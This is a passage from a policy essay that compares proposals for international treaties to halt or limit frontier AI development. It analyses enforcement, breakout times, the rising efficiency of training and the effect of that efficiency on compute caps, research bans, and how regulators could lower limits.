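*A Narrow Path* relies more on permanent institutions. Its Phase 1 treaty would create an International AI Safety Commission to set and enforce limits, a tribunal to settle disputes and a joint laboratory called GUARD. The laboratory gives governments an incentive to join, because members would share in research that none could lawfully do alone. The executive board is the weak point because a major power with a veto could protect itself or an ally from punishment, as the plan's critics noticed in 2024.

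Keep the Future Human starts with American power and adds institutions later. The president would ask companies to stay below the training limit, including foreign companies that do business in the United States or use chips made there. The condition on where chips are made covers less than it seems to, because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan. A rule based on where companies design the chips would cover far more.

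The United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency and its members would agree on limits, which each member would write into its own law. Chips would report their use directly to the agency. Members would receive technical help, while export controls would keep the best hardware from countries that stayed out.

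Aguirre's proposal would also make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence, with possible criminal penalties in the worst cases. This could be very effective where the government wants to enforce the rule, since a chief executive can more easily ignore a fine paid by the company than a prison sentence. It would not work against a government that has ordered its companies to break the limit. For that case, Aguirre's example offers little besides export controls.

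In the Pause Button paper, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose combining export controls and production limits with chips that enforce a FLOP cap or stop working without a licence. If these locks worked, a cheat's data centre would shut itself down, so nobody would have to attack it. The proposal is stronger against companies and smugglers than against governments, which could leave the scheme and try to break the locks or use unlocked chips from their own factories.

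| Proposal | Why a state would cooperate | Pressure on a state that stays out | Response to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Peaceful benefits of AI and a promise of safety | Export controls and American superiority | Superintelligence enforces the rules |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Fear of sabotage, and of terrorists with AI | Threats against any bid for dominance | Sabotage, in rising steps |
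| Aguirre | Access to chips and technical help | Export controls | Loss of permission to compute; prosecution of executives |
| Scher and colleagues | Fear of extinction, access to AI infrastructure and security | No chips, sanctions, visa bans | Challenge inspections, then disruption |

### Whether a treaty needs force

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a treaty unenforceable if nobody is prepared to use force against those who break it. Hendrycks and Khoja build on this to argue that deterrence should come first. They say governments won't rush to build inspection systems without a strong reason, and that the danger of sabotage would give them one. States could then use the inspections to police a proper agreement.

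MIRI's researchers mostly agree with MAIM about using force, which is why their draft treaty includes disruption. Their critique of MAIM notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Unlike MAIM, they want governments to agree on visible limits first, so that threats are tied to something inspectors can check.

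MIRI's argument is stronger. A threat works best when the other side knows what to avoid and can show that it has avoided it. A rule about registered chips allows both, while MAIM as first described allows neither. But Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right about how governments will come to accept such a rule. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other inspect its best data centres out of goodwill, though fear of sabotage may persuade them to. The Americans and the Soviets also accepted inspections only after decades of threatening each other.

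*Keep the Future Human* shows how much a treaty can achieve without force. Export controls can hold back for years a country that depends on imported chips, but China already makes some of its own. A treaty enforced through trade alone would therefore restrain China only as long as China chose to comply.

### Breakout from declared data centres

Force also has to arrive in time. In the MIRI draft, owners keep their chips and go on using them to run existing models. A country that leaves the agreement therefore already has the machinery to build what the agreement forbids. Suppose it has a million H100-equivalents, somewhat fewer than China had made or legally imported by the end of 2025. On the draft's assumptions, each performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

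10²⁷ FLOP ÷ (10⁶ × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

The country could complete a training run twice the size of Grok 4's in under two weeks if all its chips could work together, though it would take longer if they were at separate sites. Even so, sanctions take months to have an effect, and a coalition that relied on them would still be drafting its sanctions list when the run finished.

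The coalition would have more time than the calculated figure, because one large training run would not necessarily produce superintelligence. Nobody knows how much training that would take. The country would need many experiments before its main run, and after a ten-year halt it might have few researchers with recent experience of large models. Expelling foreign inspectors would also alert the coalition. The real breakout time could be a year or more, or a few months if the country had prepared in secret.

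China would also face more risk than the United States if the agreement collapsed. According to Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If both left the agreement on the same day, the United States could finish a given training run in about a seventh of the time. Chinese negotiators have good reason to take this into account, and might ask Washington to give up chips until the two countries were closer to equal. That would add a hard negotiation about hardware to the one about training limits.

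Governments could lengthen the breakout time by destroying chips, but people would lose much of the benefit of existing AI, and keeping that benefit is one of the draft's main attractions. They could also cap production so that the stock stopped growing, or rely on the off-switches at the large sites, but a government that had left the agreement would control its own switches. The last safeguard is that rivals know where the data centres are and could attack them. The halt and MAIM both depend on this, so a government that began to bury its declared data centres would alarm supporters of both.

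Delaney argues that even if MAIM slows both countries for a while, each will feel pressure to break out first unless it can verify that the other has not started. Inspections reduce that pressure more reliably than threats because they let a government that is behaving well prove it.

### Where governments and developers stood in late 2026

In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). This is closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues need, because an incident channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack, and officials could use the dialogue to explain what kind of project would alarm them. The halt that Scher and colleagues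 propose needs the two governments to agree on a training limit, open their data centres and put pressure on everyone else. The dialogue gives them a place to start negotiating but commits them to none of this.

Four days after that announcement, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described the arrangement as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord, which is voluntary and legally unenforceable, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Aguirre's scheme begins with the American government asking companies to stop at a set amount of compute, but the accord sets no such amount. Its auditors could become useful if Congress later passed a limit for them to check. They would still check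 only American companies, so a Chinese official would learn little from their reports.

Some of the pressure came from AI developers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

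Evaluators who work inside a company could see things that satellites can't, such as how much of its research is done by AI systems, which a government would need to know to detect a recursion. But they would be there at the company's invitation, and a rival government would want to send its own people. The other two steps depend on competitors and foreign governments that had made no comparable commitment. Pacing also differs from halting. It fits the slow, supervised development that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for, whereas the MIRI draft would forbid new models on the scale of GPT-4.

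## Keeping controls effective as training gets cheaper

Even if the United States and China agreed on a training cap and every developer obeyed it, researchers could still learn to get more capability out of the allowed compute, so the cap would protect people less each year. A simple formula with two inputs can estimate how long the cap would remain effective, but nobody knows either input well.

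### How long a cap lasts

Let D be the training compute, in FLOP, that it would take to build a dangerous model with today's methods, and let C be the cap. Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for any given capability by g every year. After t years, the dangerous model needs only D/gᵗ FLOP. Developers can build it under the cap once that figure has fallen to C, which happens after

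t = ln(D/C) ÷ ln(g) years

The MIRI draft sets C at 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody knows D, so this example assumes 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 100 times C. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the cap lasts ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or about 4.2 years. The table also shows faster efficiency gains and a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, which Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to the Pause Button paper.

| Efficiency gain per year | A cap of 10²⁴ lasts | A cap of 10²⁵ lasts | MIRI's 16-chip line must fall to one chip after |
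|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 1.0 year | 1.2 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 10 months | 1.0 year |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 7 months | 8 months |

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set their caps at 10²⁷ FLOP. In this example, those caps are above D from the start, so they would never stop the dangerous model. They would last as long as MIRI's cap only if D were 10²⁹ FLOP.

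The last column shows how quickly the clusters inspectors must find would shrink. At a threefold yearly gain, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to five or six chips after one year and to a single chip after two and a half years.

D matters as much as g. With a threefold yearly efficiency gain, each tenfold increase in D adds 2.1 years to the life of a cap. MIRI's cap would last 2.1 years if D were 10²⁵ and 8.4 years if it were 10²⁸. Someone who is confident that superintelligence needs far more training than any model has had can therefore worry much less about efficiency gains than someone who thinks it is close.

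If training efficiency kept tripling every year, it would grow by a factor of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, over a 20-year halt. The regulator would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one H100 performs in less than a second. The trend presumably has to stop before that, but nobody knows where. Scher and colleagues point out that today's models need far more data to learn than people do, which suggests there is still a lot of room for efficiency to improve.

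The formula is more useful for finding the highest g that a long halt could tolerate. If D is 100 times C, a cap lasts 20 years only if g is at most 100^(1/20), or about 1.26. For 30 years, the limit is about 1.17. So for a 20-year halt, something would have to cut g from 3 to about 1.26 and keep it there the whole time.

For a small state or a terrorist group, the cost in dollars matters more than the number of FLOP, and chips get cheaper too. Suppose a dollar buys 30 percent more computation each year. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency then divides the cost of a given capability by 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 each year. At Clark's 2024 prices, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $100 million. An equally capable model would cost $1 million after 3.4 years, or after 4.2 years if the price of computation stayed the same.

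### How well anyone knows the rate

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others that MIRI's draft relies on. The figure covers only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, and progress was uneven even in that period. By the paper's estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

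*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists two other sources with nearly the same rate. Dario Amodei's 2025 figure of about fourfold was a guess, and a paper by Gundlach and others found about threefold for the price of running models, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Measuring progress over many years is hard because tests soon become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into one scale. It gives each model a capability number and each test a difficulty number, chosen to best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models. A model's expected score is 50 percent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability.

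They then separated the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. They used families of similarly built models to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone, and credited the rest of the rise over time to better methods. Their estimates were higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. The weak point is the estimate of compute's effect, which uses only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

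MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures, using a simpler method. For a chosen score on an index of ten tests, it fits a line through the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. Across a series of scores, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year from 2023 to 2025. A weighted average gave a factor of about 60.

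A cap on training compute can allow a new model while ruling out an older, weaker one. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model did better on the tests with about a tenth of the training compute. Its estimated 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP is just below MIRI's cap, while the older model is well above it. The newer model does use many more tokens per answer, so some of the compute saved in training is used up in running it.

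The best reason to distrust the method is how widely its individual results vary, from a yearly gain of about twofold for one score to 30,000-fold for another. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the result depended on models like Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. (The same caution applies to the comparison between Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 in Epoch AI's figures.) When the analysis was rerun without Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44, and Shah withdrew that objection.

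Shah's other objections are stronger. Developers may have trained newer models on the test questions or tuned them to score well on the tests. Reasoning models also score higher by computing for longer when they answer, and training FLOP doesn't include that compute. But he agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress. He predicted that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall 13-fold in a year, while the author predicted a 20-fold fall. The DeepSeek model took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so either fall would bring an equally capable model under MIRI's cap within a year.

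The author's overall estimate is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys published estimates, which run from 1.1 to 300, and settles on a best guess of 10, with a range from 2 to 50. Its author adds that this guess could easily change. A government could reasonably plan on a factor of 10 a year for abilities that some model already has, but it should expect to be wrong by a large factor.

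### Which rate would survive a halt

These figures apply to a world in which companies keep training larger models, which a halt is supposed to end. The rates of 16 and 60 measure how fast developers catch up to a level that someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. Followers can train on the leading model's answers and use that model to write or filter their data, and they already know that the level is possible.

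A halt would stop new leading models from appearing but leave the old ones running. If the danger is something a 2026 model can already do, such as helping with a cyberattack, followers could still catch up with that model while staying under the cap. But if the danger is superintelligence, they would have no superintelligent model to catch up with. The bottom rows of the table therefore apply much better to terrorism than to superintelligence, the problem MIRI most wants to solve.

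The slower rates might fall as well, because some methods help large training runs more than small ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute for the same result, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed only a twenty-sixth. If the trend held up to 10²³ FLOP, it would need less than 1/20,000. On this account, much of the yearly gain came from applying a few old ideas in larger runs, where they help more. If a cap froze the size of runs, that part of the gain would stop.

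The extrapolation covers about five powers of ten, so the 20,000 figure is not reliable. But the general point has other support. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Researchers under a cap could not check whether a promising idea still works at 10²⁶ FLOP.

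They could still test a great deal below that. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 unmonitored H100s perform 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in about two seconds, so a small group could have seen the transformer's 26-fold advantage almost immediately. It could run a test of 10¹⁸ FLOP every minute, or nearly 1,400 a day. Finding a good new design is much harder than confirming a known one, and some ideas that work in small tests fail in large runs, but a compute cap alone does not make it impractical to search for new designs this way.

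Better data is the other main source of progress, and may account for most of it. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages and now pay companies for carefully chosen or purpose-written material. They also distil large models into smaller ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its parent model's capabilities for 3 percent of the compute. If a halt let people keep using existing models, they could use them to write training data, so progress from better data would not stop as soon as the agreement came into force.

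A halt would probably slow efficiency growth, but there is little reason to think a cap by itself would bring it down to 26 percent a year. A few large advances could also exhaust the margin, even without steady progress. If D is 100 times C, two advances as large as the transformer would use up a factor of 52, and a third would take the total far past 100.

### Leaders benefit too

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that cheaper training helps leading developers as well as small ones, since a company with 100 times as many chips can use the same new method in a run 100 times as large. The leader should therefore find a dangerous ability first, which gives it and its government some time to prepare before others reach the same level.

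More recent evidence suggests that this warning time is short. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models scored within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale, while the best score rose by 0.55 units a year. The lowest-scoring of the ten was therefore about four months behind the best. Open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind.

A halt would remove even this warning, because the law would keep the leaders at the cap. The first developer to discover what a better method can do in a large run would be one breaking the agreement. Supporters of a halt can reply that they would rather have no leader than one that reaches superintelligence with four months to spare, which is a good reply if they are right about the danger. But without a leader, a halt depends more on preventing anyone from finding better methods.

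### Banning the research

Scher and colleagues draw this conclusion openly. Capability comes from compute and methods together, so limiting only compute lets it keep growing through methods. Article VIII of their draft would restrict research of four kinds:

- ways of training general-purpose AI that make it much more capable or much cheaper to build
- ways of training across scattered sites, or of evading the compute limits
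- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The ban on efficient chips helps inspectors find hidden data centres, since one that uses less electricity is easier to hide. An international research office would classify this work as "controlled", which governments must monitor, or "banned", which nobody may fund, host, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing diseases or designing materials, would remain legal. The office could extend the ban beyond neural networks if another approach to AI began to look dangerous.

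Under Article IX, each country would set up an enforcement agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted work and track where they are employed. Some organisations would have auditors from both countries on site.

The small number of people involved makes this more plausible. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget. Governments could know where all of those people work and could pay them well to do something else. The precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

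Finding the next 150 is much harder. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge. A secret project with thousands of chips needs builders, electricians and money, but a new training method may need only a few people and a modest computer. The draft acknowledges that small groups working on alternatives to neural networks could escape notice.

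A ban on publishing and funding research would probably slow progress mainly by stopping the field's normal work, in which researchers publish methods, companies pay for them, and thousands of others test and improve them. Most scientists obey the law and want a salary, so the ban would remove most of that effort even if nobody were caught breaking it. A 20-year halt requires slowing progress to 1.26-fold a year. If the starting rate is threefold a year, that is a cut of about four-fifths on a logarithmic scale, which the ban could plausibly achieve. If the starting rate is tenfold, the cut would have to be nine-tenths. Nobody has tried a comparable ban in a field this large.

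Atomic secrets are the closest precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. The courts haven't settled whether this is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that wanted to describe the hydrogen bomb. Cryptography is a less encouraging example, because its methods spread even though the US government classed it as a weapon for export purposes until 1996.

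Automated researchers would also undermine Article IX. Officials can interview human researchers and check who employs them, but a company could run thousands of copies of an existing model on permitted chips to search for better training methods, and only controls on inference would stop that.

### What a ban would cost

A ban on better training methods would keep training expensive for everyone, including hospitals and universities that want modest models for harmless purposes. It would also restrict some safety research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more useful, and officials would have to decide whether the technique also makes the model more capable. Cautious officials could slow the alignment research that the halt is meant to allow time for.

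Work on data is an even harder case. The draft counts data selection and generation among the methods used to build leading models. But cleaning up a collection of medical papers is ordinary work in an exempt field, and the result might also improve a general model. A ban that ignored data might miss most of the progress, but covering data thoroughly would mean applying the ban to many offices that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

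Scher and colleagues acknowledge that any list of researchers whom the state interviews and follows from job to job is open to abuse. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. As safeguards, they suggest narrow powers, public reporting and control by several countries. These would help in a democracy, but a government that already monitors its scientists would gain an internationally approved reason to do so.

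Their main reply is that without a research ban, governments would eventually have to watch what everyone does on home computers. They doubt this is possible and consider it wrong in any case. They also call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and say they propose it only because a halt fails without it.

This is right given their aim, because the arithmetic shows that compute limits alone could not sustain a 20-year halt, and restricting several thousand specialists is better than inspecting several billion devices. The argument is weaker for a pause of three or four years, because the cap might stay effective that long anyway. For a short pause, a government could restrict training across scattered sites and the publication of major efficiency gains, and leave most other research alone.

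### Lowering the limits

A regulator can also respond to better methods by lowering the cap. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical agency immediately change the training limits, the 16-chip threshold or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, which requires both the United States and China to agree. A full review conference would meet only every three years.

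Thirty days is fast enough, because even if methods improved 60-fold a year, they would improve by only about 40 percent in a month. The problem is the veto. If the agency lowered the cap after a worrying discovery, either government could restore the old limit by withholding its approval. It would be safer for an emergency reduction to stay in force until both governments voted to lift it. The Council can already recall the head of the agency, which gives some protection against reckless use of this power.

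The agency also has to notice when methods improve. It would test legally trained models and look for new ways of prompting old ones. But the legal runs it monitors can use only approved techniques, so a secret group's new method would not appear in these tests. Most of the efficiency estimates discussed above depend on published models, and a research ban would remove much of that evidence. The agency might be unable to tell for years whether the ban was working or being widely evaded.

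The cap can also be lowered only as far as inspectors can enforce it. At a threefold yearly gain, the agency would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in 4.2 years. Sixteen unmonitored H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in a week, so the lower cap would do little unless the 16-chip line also fell. Halving the line to eight chips, as the draft allows, would offset less than eight months of progress at that rate.

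The expert panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could keep a limit up to date as long as developers publish their results, but it would miss an efficient model that someone kept secret. Their paper relies more on locks inside chips, which count operations. If training a dangerous model comes to take a hundredth as many operations, a lock still set to the old limit will not stop it.

Aguirre's rule counts a parent model's compute toward any model distilled from it, which deals well with one way that training gets cheaper. But the rule hardly matters at his cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, because most parent models are under the cap too. It would be far more useful at MIRI's lower cap, and Scher and colleagues could add it to their draft without changing anything else.

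In *A Narrow Path*, the international commission would set the limits, so it could lower them. A 20-year ban on superintelligence would be very unlikely to work if the cap stayed at 10²⁷ FLOP throughout. The plan's ban on AI that improves AI would remove one source of faster progress, but human researchers achieved the historical threefold rate without much help from AI.

### What each plan assumes about cheaper training

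Only some of the plans state an assumption about efficiency. For the others, readers have to infer it from what the plan needs in order to work.

| Proposal | What it states | What it also needs to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Compute for a given capability falls threefold a year, and a halt must interrupt this | A research ban slows progress by four-fifths or more for decades |
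| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Better methods will make fixed limits obsolete, so experts must revise them | The panel hears about a better method before anyone misuses it |
| Aguirre | An international agency can lower the cap | Dangerous models need more than 10²⁷ FLOP, or the agency acts early |
| Miotti and colleagues | An international commission sets the limits | The commission lowers them repeatedly for 20 years |
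| Hendrycks and colleagues | Denying chips and weights to rogue actors is temporary | Defences improve before those actors can afford to train their own models |
| Aschenbrenner | Efficiency grows about threefold a year and is worth as much as extra compute | Secrecy keeps most of the gains from China |

Hendrycks and colleagues propose no cap on training compute, and cheaper training does not contradict their plan, but it limits how long the plan can work. Suppose a model that could help an amateur make a virus cost $100 million to train. If the cost of catching up fell 20-fold each year, as MIRI's author expects, matching that model would cost $5 million after one year, $250,000 after two and $12,500 after three. Epoch AI also worries that novices may soon be able to train such models themselves.

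A government would need at least about three years to stockpile protective equipment and repair its most exposed systems, so the plan could work if governments started before the model existed. But a terrorist group would probably not wait that long, because it could download an open-weight model of similar ability much sooner unless governments prevented its release.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors, which could check many more sites than people can. That would help as smaller clusters become dangerous. Finding undeclared sites is harder, and AI inspectors would not help with it.

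Aschenbrenner is the only one who wants efficiency to keep growing, as long as the gains stay in America. But he also expects automated researchers to make ten years of progress in one. At the threefold yearly rate, that would multiply efficiency by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. In the illustration above, the compute needed to train a dangerous model would then fall below MIRI's cap in five months.

Whether such an acceleration is possible is disputed, partly because automated researchers would still need compute for their experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if it is possible, rules that were adequate at the start could quickly become inadequate. No inspection agency could then lower its limits fast enough to keep up. A halt based on training compute therefore has to either begin before models can do most AI research on their own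 or control what people use existing models for.
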